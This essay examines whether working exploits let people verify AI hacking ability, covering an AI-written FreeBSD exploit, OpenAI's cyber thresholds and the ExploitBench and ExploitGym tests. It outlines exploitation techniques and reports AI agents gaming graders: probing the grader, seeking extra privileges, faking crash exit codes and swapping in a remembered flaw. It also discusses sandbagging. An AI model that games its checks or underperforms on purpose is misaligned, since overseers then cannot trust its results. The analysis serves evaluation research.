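# Cyber offense thresholds and whether working exploits keep AI hacking capability verifiable

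## The argument that a working exploit settles the question

An exploit is an input or program that uses a software flaw to produce a forbidden effect, such as reading a secret file or running commands on someone else's computer. A person can test an exploit by running it and checking whether the effect occurs. People who study AI therefore often cite hacking as an ability that humans could still check in a system that hacked better than they do. Several AI companies' safety policies include capability thresholds for hacking, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A working exploit seems to be evidence that leaves little room for argument about whether a model has reached such a threshold.

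### Vulnerabilities and exploits

An exploit uses a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference entry from an American center that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines the term as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The causes it lists include programming mistakes, configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems.

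In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic report that the company's language model Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old programming mistake in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The model had no human help after the opening instruction. The mistake was in the code that lets a FreeBSD machine share files over a network. To check who was connecting, that code copied part of the incoming message into a region of memory with 96 bytes of free space, but its only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. A stranger on the internet could therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the space, over memory that included the address to which the processor would return after copying.

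Mythos Preview then wrote the exploit, which overwrote that return address so that the processor ran fragments of FreeBSD's own code in a new order. Together, the fragments added the attacker's key to the list of keys that give access to the root account, which has full control of the machine. The sequence was more than 1,000 bytes long and only 200 would fit, so the model split it across six messages.

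Arbitrary code execution means that an attacker can make a target run instructions of the attacker's choice. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on tasks built from 898 real vulnerabilities. The goal of every task is unauthorized code execution, chosen because it is among the most severe outcomes and makes others possible, such as stealing secrets or hijacking computing power.

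To defend against such attacks, operating systems and compilers include mitigations, which make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. One common mitigation, the stack canary, is a secret value placed in memory in front of the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the canary, and the program halts if it detects the change. Another, address space layout randomization, moves code and data to unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker does not know which address to write. Neither protected the FreeBSD code. The compiler had put canaries only into functions that handle arrays of characters, and this function handled an array of integers. FreeBSD also loads its kernel, the core of the operating system, at a predictable address. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have called the flaw unexploitable from the source code alone, and they learned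 otherwise only from the attempt to exploit it.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. A researcher who finds a flaw often starts with a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real, usually by crashing the program, but doesn't give an attacker control. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that processes video for nearly every major service. A single frame cut into 65,536 slices, where ordinary video has a handful, makes FFmpeg write outside its allotted memory and crash. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn that crash into a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test that uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, treats triggering a bug and turning it into code execution as "fundamentally different tasks".

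AI models' skills at finding and exploiting software flaws have not advanced at the same pace. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found a series of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research organization's review of the public evidence, likewise found a large advance in exploitation and an unclear one in discovery.

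*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) calls a reported flaw a hypothesis until someone exploits it, and language models have made such reports easy to produce. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after poor AI-written reports grew to about a fifth of those they received. Oke and colleagues also sampled the 1,560 reviewed security advisories that GitHub's public database published in May 2026, and estimate that about half came without a working exploit. A reader of such an advisory learns that a flaw exists but not whether an attacker could use it on the reader's system.

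Researchers also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is unknown to the software's maintainers and has no fix. An N-day is publicly known, and the latest version of the software usually fixes it, though many machines still run older versions. Red Hat, a company that distributes a version of Linux, notes that some people call any unpatched flaw a zero-day, while others reserve the word for unpublished flaws. The distinction matters in tests of AI because a model may have read about an N-day in its training data and may repeat an attack it has seen, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, it cannot have read about a flaw that nobody had found.

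### Why checking is cheap

Suppose an examiner generates a random 128-bit number, stores it in a file that only a machine's root account can read, gives an AI model ordinary network access to the machine, and asks for the number. Hackers call such a secret string a flag, and a self-contained problem of this sort a capture-the-flag test. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so even a model that had made a billion guesses every second since the Big Bang would have had only about one chance in a trillion of hitting the right one. A model that returns the right number has therefore broken in or otherwise obtained it. The examiner can check the answer by comparing two short strings, without knowing how the model got it.

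Checking the model's answer against the secret can prove that the model has the secret, but not how it got it. The model might have found a copy left in a log, or used an easier flaw than the one under test. Wang and colleagues place a freshly generated secret, called a flag, on each target, where it can be reached only through unauthorized code execution. They still call capturing the flag "necessary but not sufficient" for success, and an AI judge then checks the record of the attempt for shortcuts.

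Flags suit attacks that read secrets. For other effects, an examiner can inspect the target itself. Oke and colleagues built a program that writes exploits for web applications and includes an independent checker for eight effects. The checker can test, for instance, whether a certain database row now holds the attacker's value, or whether the target has connected to a listening program that the attacking model cannot reach by itself.

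The security researcher Sean Heelan explains the principle behind all such checks in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. An exploit lets its user do something they should not be able to do, so if they can do it after running the exploit, the exploit works. Heelan had AI agents attack QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code and normally cannot open a network connection or start another program. The test harness listened for a connection, ran the exploit, and sent a command that would open one. If the connection arrived, the exploit had worked. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits, and no human had to study one to grade it. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Simon Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek as saying that exploit outcomes are "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials".

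Anthropic's own staff have already had to check AI-written exploits that they may not fully understand. Carlini and colleagues spent several days checking and writing up two that Mythos Preview had written for known flaws in the Linux kernel. They are not kernel developers, and they say they would be surprised if their explanation were right in every detail. But they are very confident that the exploits work, because running them gives root access.

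Hacking is one example of a task that is much easier to check than to solve, a pattern the AI researcher Jason Wei describes in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku, for instance, may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a diet that anyone could propose in a sentence would take years of trials to confirm. Wei adds that people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, as a teacher does by preparing an answer key. The flag is such an answer key. Once the examiner has planted the secret and closed off the other routes to it, each attempt takes almost no work to grade.

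Exploits are easy to check, which makes hacking ability easy to measure but may also be a reason why AI systems get good at hacking early. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, since a training process can try, grade and adjust many times. Heelan gives two conditions for hacking work to become a matter of how much computing an attacker can buy. An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, and there must be a fast and accurate way to check them.

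A test cannot verify a model's motives in the same way. To learn whether a model would deceive its developers if it could get away with it, an examiner has to know how it would act in situations that no test reproduces, including ones where it has good grounds to think that nobody is watching. Good behavior in a test does not show that a model is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy model that recognized the test would also behave well, and there is no secret string that only a well-meaning model could return. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview considers patterns of use, experience with earlier models, the monitoring of training, and abilities such as keeping secrets. An ability is easier to verify because a system cannot fake a hard feat. If it returns the flag, it had some way of getting it. But a system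 can hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so a failed test of ability also raises the question of motive.

### The five premises

The argument from "this exploit works" to "people can tell whether an AI system has reached a dangerous level of hacking ability" has five premises.

- Effect: running an exploit shows whether it works.
- Means: the grader credits only the ability under test, so that a model cannot pass by a leak, a shortcut or a remembered answer.
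- Target: the system under attack in the test resembles the systems that the threshold describes.
- Failure: when a model produces no working exploit, that is evidence that it lacks the ability.
- Composition: the threshold consists of effects that a run can show.

If all five hold, examiners can check a system's cyber capability even when the system is more skilled than they are. They would need to know what the forbidden effect is and how to recognize it, but not how the system produced it.

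An examiner who declares that a model has reached a threshold relies on the premises about effect, means, target and composition. A verdict that the model has not reached it also relies on the failure premise, but doesn't need the means premise because there is no undeserved pass to rule out.

Effect has the firmest support of the five, but its strength varies with the type of flaw. With memory errors like the one in FreeBSD, a standard tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when it touches memory it should not, which makes false reports rare. Anthropic sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all proved genuine. Logic flaws are harder to confirm because the program performs no illegal operation that a tool could catch. It does something its designers did not intend, such as letting a user in without a password. Carlini and colleagues say that with these flaws they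 lose their near-perfect way of confirming the model's reports. The difficulty comes from the "implicit" policy in CERT/CC's definition, because a check can detect a violation only if someone has first said what counts as one. An examiner who plants a flag does this with the unambiguous rule "nobody without root access may read this file." When a model finds a flaw in real software, people may still have to argue over whether the behavior was forbidden.

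Running an exploit cannot establish the claims about target and composition, because they concern how well the test matches the world. Heelan notes that QuickJS is real software but at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so success against it makes success against a major browser likely but does not demonstrate it. Heelan also separates writing an exploit from much of the rest of an intrusion. An agent can search for an exploit offline, fail a thousand times at no risk, and use only the version that works. To move through a live network, keep access to it and carry data out, the agent has to do some of its searching on the victim's own machines, where one wrong step may alert the defenders and end the operation. If a threshold is defined in terms of whole attacks, working exploits may cover only part of it.

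### Success and failure as evidence

A single success proves that a model can break into a machine, at least on that target and with that help, but a failure proves only that it did not break in on that occasion. To prove that the model cannot break in, evaluators would have to rule out every attempt it might make, with any tools and any amount of time. Security engineers face the same imbalance, because one exploit shows that a program is insecure but no number of failed attacks shows that it is secure.

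A model without the ability has a 2^-128 chance of returning the correct flag, provided that the flag has not leaked, so one correct answer should convince even an examiner who began as a firm skeptic. But the chance that an able model fails a given attempt may be close to one. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and Carlini and colleagues stress that nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. An examiner who had paid for a single run would most likely have missed the flaw, and might well have attributed the miss to the model's limits.

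Failure also has more possible causes than success. The examiner may have allowed too few attempts or supplied poor tools, the target may contain no exploitable flaw, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. In Anthropic's work on the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found several flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defense. Yet the same model wrote nearly a dozen exploits that give an ordinary user of a Linux machine root access by chaining two, three or four vulnerabilities. The remote failures therefore support a conclusion only about remote attacks on Linux at that level of effort, since the model could exploit the kernel locally.

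Heelan asks AI companies to run their agents against the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to report their effort as well as their results by publishing how much computation they used and how many exploits they got. Even a result of zero would be welcome if they used a very large amount of computation. The request bears on the verdict that matters most to a company with a model to release, which is that the model falls short of the threshold. The company has to reach that verdict to release the model without the stronger safeguards, and the verdict rests on the failure premise, which a working exploit does not help establish.

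## Which cyber abilities AI companies treat as dangerous

A company has to define a dangerous level of hacking ability before it can judge whether a model has reached it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, first published its policy on dangerous abilities in December 2023 and judged its 2026 models by the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, each with two capability thresholds, High and Critical: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's policy when it chose which areas to track, and it adopted reports that parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

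OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must be harm that people could not already cause with older tools, such as those of 2021. It must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". By listing cybersecurity, OpenAI has in effect accepted something close to the composition premise, that a dangerous level of hacking ability consists of things a test can show, but the wording of its thresholds makes that premise hard to defend.

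### High and Critical

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose maintainers have added defenses against attack, or the "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI introduces these two ways with the word "including", so a model that removed some other bottleneck might also qualify.

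Critical has two conditions, one about exploits and one about whole attacks, and a model that satisfies either has reached the threshold.

- Exploit condition: a model equipped with tools can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and can do it "without human intervention".
- Attack condition: a model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it "only a high level desired goal".

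OpenAI's High threshold is meant to capture a large increase in existing dangers, such as more of the attacks that criminals carry out today. Its Critical threshold is for a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At that level, OpenAI worries that one person or group acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Under its framework, OpenAI requires a High model to have protection against theft, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. In April 2025 it had not specified them, and it expected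 to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) also describes the High level, as covering models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or that can meaningfully assist with complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. This description is narrower than the framework's in specifying zero-days, which the framework does not mention, so a model that automated attacks through publicly known flaws could still reach High under the framework. It is also broader, because a model that only assists a human intruder could count, while the framework refers to automating operations.

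The later description also brings High close to Critical. A model that writes zero-day exploits against well-defended systems already does most of what the exploit condition for Critical describes. The remaining differences are whether it can do so in "many" systems, at "all severity levels", in "critical" systems and without human help. A working exploit does not establish any of these by itself.

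### The version written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of cyber thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

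The document defines cyber offense risk as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems. A model could do this by making attacks possible for people who could not mount them before, or by making capable attackers more destructive. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

- Tier 1 models give help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods.
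- Tier 2 repeats most of the High threshold but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".
- Tier 3 repeats both conditions of the Critical threshold almost word for word.

OpenAI's examples for the tiers blur a distinction that the definitions seem to draw. The Tier 3 definition includes the phrase "novel strategies", but the Tier 2 examples include "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, along with long stealthy campaigns and short aggressive ones. An examiner who saw a model do something new would therefore still have to decide whether it was a new strategy or only a new technique.

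The legal document also sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Framework's figures are thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. Both documents describe the most dangerous hacking ability in the same way. If OpenAI had derived that description from an estimate of damage, lowering the damage by a factor of a hundred or more should have changed it. The thresholds describe what a model can do and whom it can help, and how many deaths or losses would follow is a separate judgment.

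### The wording, clause by clause

OpenAI calls its tiers "measurable thresholds". The table shows whether an examiner could settle each main phrase by running an exploit or an attack. "In part" means a run supplies some of the evidence, but only after someone has set a number or a definition.

| Wording | Level | Does a run settle it? | What else the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "functional" exploit | Critical | Yes | Only a sound grader |
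| "zero-day" | Critical | No | A search of public records, and the maintainers' word that the flaw was new to them |
| "all severity levels" | Critical | In part | A severity scale and a rule for counting |
| "many" | Critical | In part | A number |
| "hardened", "reasonably hardened" | Critical, High | No | A list of the defenses a target must have |
| "real-world critical systems" | Critical | No | A definition of "critical" |
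| "without human intervention" | Critical | In part | A full log, and a rule on which human help counts |
| "end-to-end" | Critical, High | In part | An agreed start and finish for an attack |
| "novel strategies" | Critical | No | Expert comparison with earlier attacks |
| "only a high level desired goal" | Critical | In part | A limit on how detailed the instruction may be |
| "operationally relevant" | High | No | A judgment about which flaws real attackers could use |
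| "removes existing bottlenecks" | High | No | A comparison with attackers who lack the model |
| "uplift to small organizations" | Tier 2 | No | The same comparison, made with small organizations |

Only "functional" can be confirmed by running the exploit. "Zero-day" describes what people know about a flaw, not what the software does. An exploit works just as well if the maintainers learned of the flaw last week as it does if nobody had noticed it. An examiner can usually check this easily by reporting the flaw and asking whether it was already known, but the check depends on what people say.

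"All severity levels" is ambiguous. The usual scoring system for vulnerabilities sorts them into low, medium, high and critical. If "many" means ten systems, a strict reading requires an exploit at each of the four levels in each system, or 40 in total. A looser reading requires at least one exploit in each system, with every level covered somewhere among them, so ten could be enough. Under the strict reading, even a highly skilled model could fail because a system may contain no undiscovered flaw of, say, medium severity. OpenAI may only have meant that the model isn't limited to minor flaws.

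The word "critical" could refer to what a system does or to how many people depend on it. A web browser runs on billions of devices but doesn't control a power station. OpenAI's account of the danger mentions military and industrial systems, which suggests the first meaning, but a flaw in a popular browser might give an attacker a way into those systems. The meaning matters for testing because examiners can easily obtain a browser, while few owners of industrial plants would let an AI model attack their systems.

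Some human involvement is unavoidable because people have to choose the model's target, give it tools and start the run. The exploit condition applies to a "tool-augmented" model, so tools are allowed. It is less clear whether a person may restart a stuck run, pick the most promising of a hundred attempts, or tell the model which part of a program to examine. OpenAI could adopt the standard that Mythos Preview met in the FreeBSD case, which allows no human help after the opening instruction. An examiner can check this by reading the log.

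"Novel strategies" would be difficult to verify even with a perfect log. A run can show that an attack worked, but checking whether the approach is new requires knowing the history of hacking, much of which is secret. Attackers can also do great damage with old methods, so a successful campaign doesn't necessarily use a new one.

A company could fix much of this by making its decisions in advance. For example, OpenAI could name ten products, specify the version and defenses of each, and promise to declare the exploit condition met if a model wrote working exploits for unknown flaws in at least seven of them, with no help after its first instruction. Running the exploits and asking the maintainers whether they already knew of the flaws would then show whether the model had met the condition. Choosing the products and the number seven would still require judgment, but outsiders could dispute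 those choices before anyone knew how the model had done. The list would be an answer key in Wei's sense. The attack condition would be harder to fix this way because nobody can list in advance the strategies that would count as new.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. But these tests measure proxies for the ability and do not determine whether the model has reached either level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper work such as expert-led attacks or outside evaluations. OpenAI says the finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". On the wording alone, the composition premise holds for one word of the exploit condition and could hold for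 most of the rest if OpenAI published its definitions, but it does not hold for the attack condition.

### Help to attackers

The phrases about bottlenecks and uplift raise a separate problem because they compare what attackers can do with a model to what they can do without one. If a small criminal group breaks into a company with a model's help, the attack shows that the group succeeded, but not whether it would have succeeded without the model.

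To measure uplift, or how much a model helps people hack, an examiner could give the same hacking tasks to two equally skilled groups, one with the model and one without. Suppose 12 of 40 people with the model recover the flag, and 8 of 40 without it. The grader can be certain about each of the 20 successes. But the success rates, 30% and 20%, differ by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10 points, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large. The examiner would need more people, or a much more helpful model, before concluding anything about uplift.

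The result also depends on which tools the people without the model can use. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures the model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Its cyber threshold refers only to "existing" bottlenecks, without giving a date. If the comparison group can use last year's AI models, each new model may appear to add little, even if models together have made hacking far easier than it was in 2021. A fixed date avoids this problem, but every year it becomes harder to find attackers who still work as people did then.

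Autonomy is easier to test than uplift because it needs no comparison group, but it may be a poor guide to uplift. A model that gets stuck halfway through an intrusion fails an autonomy test but could still help a person who knows how to get past the obstacle. OpenAI's 2025 description of High allows for this by including models that "meaningfully assist" with intrusions.

### "Meets" and "cannot rule out"

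A company that says a model "meets" a threshold claims to have evidence that the model has the ability. This is a stronger claim than saying the company "cannot rule out" the ability, which means only that its evidence that the model lacks the ability is too weak.

The gap between these findings comes from how the tests work. OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. These tests are easier than the threshold. A model that fails to exploit known flaws in a test environment is unlikely to exploit unknown ones across many hardened systems, so its failure is evidence that it falls short, provided that it had good tools and performed as well as it could. Once a model passes all the easier tests, the company can no longer use them to rule out the threshold, but it cannot yet conclude that the model has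 reached it.

To make a model's failure on a test better evidence that it lacks an ability, OpenAI tests models at their highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and in versions that rarely refuse. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on its real ability.

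OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. In December 2025 it said it was planning "as though" each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, after scores on capture-the-flag tests had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026 it released the first model that it "treated as" High. This policy makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than taking a needless precaution. For example, if missing a Critical model would be a hundred times as bad as adding safeguards that would prevent the harm, the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds one in a hundred.

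The same thing happened at the higher level in August 2026. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model called Astra. It had assessed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for dangerous actions. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that work with Astra now required its strictest security safeguards because the model "may" be Critical. It estimated that its monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also said that its revision of the Preparedness Framework, which it had once expected to finish before any model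 reached Critical, was still to be done.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, after more automated tests and expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Neither this announcement nor August's gave a probability. Many of the safeguards were already in place, so the new finding changed the company's precautions less than its public claim. Better tests could have overturned the August finding by showing that Astra fell short of the threshold, while critics of the September finding can also dispute how OpenAI interpreted the threshold.

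That dispute is possible because OpenAI did not state which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met. Its summary of the finding resembles the exploit condition, in softer wording. According to OpenAI, Astra can discover unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them, without "a person guiding each step". The summary does not mention severity levels or critical systems. The condition's phrase "without human intervention" excludes any human help during the work, but a model that works without a person guiding each step might still have had guidance on a few steps. OpenAI repeated nearly the same summary in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

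In November, OpenAI found that two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, met the Critical threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has no level above Critical to test for and suggests that it may need one. Among outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for cyber ability, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's scale cannot show whether one of these models is more capable than another, because all three are at its top level.

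## How tests check an exploit, from recovered flags to full control

### Capture-the-flag tests

OpenAI used to rely partly on capture-the-flag tests, or CTFs, to judge whether a model had reached its High threshold. In a CTF, the model has to recover a flag from a target built with a weakness. These tests began as contests for human hackers, and the tasks are typically "constructed puzzles with known solutions", as *ExploitBench* puts it. Wang and colleagues add that the flaws tend to be artificial and the programs fairly small.

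The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its CTF tasks into four levels, the highest being expert. At the top two levels, it gives each model five runs of up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) each and averages the results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

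Scores on OpenAI's own CTF set nearly tripled between August and November 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the set because it was saturated, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show differences in ability.

An average such as AISI's 73% could mean that a model solves about three-quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never, or that it has a 73% chance of solving each one. Repeated attempts can distinguish these cases. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports such figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program behaves without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have solved 1 − 0.441^4 of them,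 or about 96%. Most of Sol's single-attempt failures were therefore on tasks that it did not solve in any of four attempts.

A CTF also gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that finds the weakness but can't exploit it gets the same score as one that never finds it. AISI notes that even expert CTFs test skills in isolation, so it runs simulated attacks on whole networks.

### The sixteen steps of ExploitBench

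Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University designed ExploitBench, released in May 2026, to show how far a model gets before it fails. It has 16 flags instead of one, each for a step toward full control of a program. The test uses 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. V8 is a hard target. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit, even though patches exist.

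The model works as an agent, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. The agent receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and standard debugging tools. It only has to turn the flaw into an exploit, not discover it. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a time limit would penalize models on slow servers and a spending limit would penalize expensive ones.

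| Tier | Flags | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input makes V8 run the code that the patch changed |
| 4 | 3 | Its input makes the flawed version of V8 crash or misbehave |
| 3 | 4 | It controls some of V8's memory, but only within the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such damage |
| 2 | 5 | It can locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | It can redirect the program and, as the last step, run code of its own choosing |

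For Tier 4, the grader runs the agent's input on two versions of V8, one with the flaw and one with the patch. If only the flawed version crashes, the flaw is the likely cause, because the patch is the main difference between the two. If both crash, the result is no evidence that the agent triggered the flaw, because programs crash for many reasons.

In the tiers above that, the grader sets fresh random challenges. To test whether an agent can read a protected part of memory, it writes a random number there and asks the agent's program to return it. A program that can't read the memory has to guess, and in the easiest version, which uses a 32-bit number, a guess has about one chance in four billion of being right. The grader repeats the challenge three times with new numbers and a new arrangement of memory, and gives credit only if the program succeeds every time. An agent may submit as many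 programs as it likes, but even a million submissions would have less than one chance in 10^22 of passing by luck. The test for running code also relies on a new random value, which the agent's program must use in an action that JavaScript alone can't make V8 perform.

Random challenges also prevent an agent from passing by copying numbers from a published exploit. Lee and Brumley reviewed 615 runs and found 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, some leaked in an earlier run of the program and others guessed. None earned credit, because the correct addresses changed each round. They also found 21 cases in which agents tried to inspect the grader, gain extra privileges or write files where they were not allowed to, all of which failed. In early prototypes, an agent could cheat by reading the grader's secrets from disk or by faking a crash, which it did by ending the program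 with the exit code of a crash.

Nine models each had three attempts at every flaw, and a step counted if any attempt reached it. All nine reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, which is unsurprising since the patch shows where that code is. The table shows, for each of five models, the number of flaws on which it got further.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
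|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would have given the last four models the same score of zero. ExploitBench shows that three of them could usually trigger a flaw and sometimes build on it, but the sandbox stopped them. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, got past the sandbox on half of the flaws. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to run its own code in any setup, and it did so on one flaw, working through Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. When Lee and Brumley added reminders during the run, GPT-5.5 reached Tier 3 on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8.

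On one flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded by a route that Lee and the author of the original exploit had earlier discussed and rejected as too complex to carry out reliably. This is good evidence for the effect premise, since the grader confirmed an exploit that specialists had thought impractical, without needing an estimate of its difficulty.

Four months after ExploitBench appeared, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra did so even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. Under OpenAI's scoring rule, a model gets full marks for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of five attempts, so Astra must have done this at least once for each of the 41 flaws. The comparison with Mythos Preview's 18 flaws slightly favors Astra, because Mythos Preview had only three attempts at each.

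ExploitBench scores can also depend on how the scorer combines attempts. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, charts the average fraction of flags across attempts. Suppose a model earns all 16 flags for a flaw in one attempt and 8 in each of four others. It would score 100% under OpenAI's rule, but its average would be 48 flags out of 80, or 60%. The 100% is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve, and the 60% is closer to what a single attempt would usually achieve.

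### Which flaw the exploit used

OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect score may be inflated. In one task, Astra received the description and patch of a flaw from 2023 but failed to write a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, published in 2024, and used that to run its own code, and the grader gave it credit.

The random challenges worked as intended, because Astra did take control of V8. But they test only whether an agent has gained control, not which flaw it used. The comparison with the patched version would probably have exposed the substitution, since a patch for the first flaw would have left the second in place, but the highest steps don't depend on that comparison. *ExploitBench* argues that its graders are "aligned by design" with the ability under test and need no extra check for shortcuts. Astra's result is a counterexample, and tests on other old software could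 easily have the same problem. A version of V8 from 2023, for example, contains the intended flaw and many others that people have since found and published.

Giving Astra credit was right if the score is supposed to measure whether it could break into that version of V8, but wrong if the score is supposed to measure whether it could exploit the assigned flaw. The result is weak evidence of how Astra would do against software with no published flaws, because the exploit began with something Astra remembered.

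In Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym, the agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to develop it into an exploit that captures a flag. An AI judge must also confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel.

The judge lowered the scores considerably. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 of them through the intended flaw. Counting only confirmed successes widened the gap between the two models from 16 tasks to 37. Wang and colleagues read the records and saw two patterns. More often, an agent studying the assigned flaw noticed a more useful one nearby and switched to it. Less often, the agent decided that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program.

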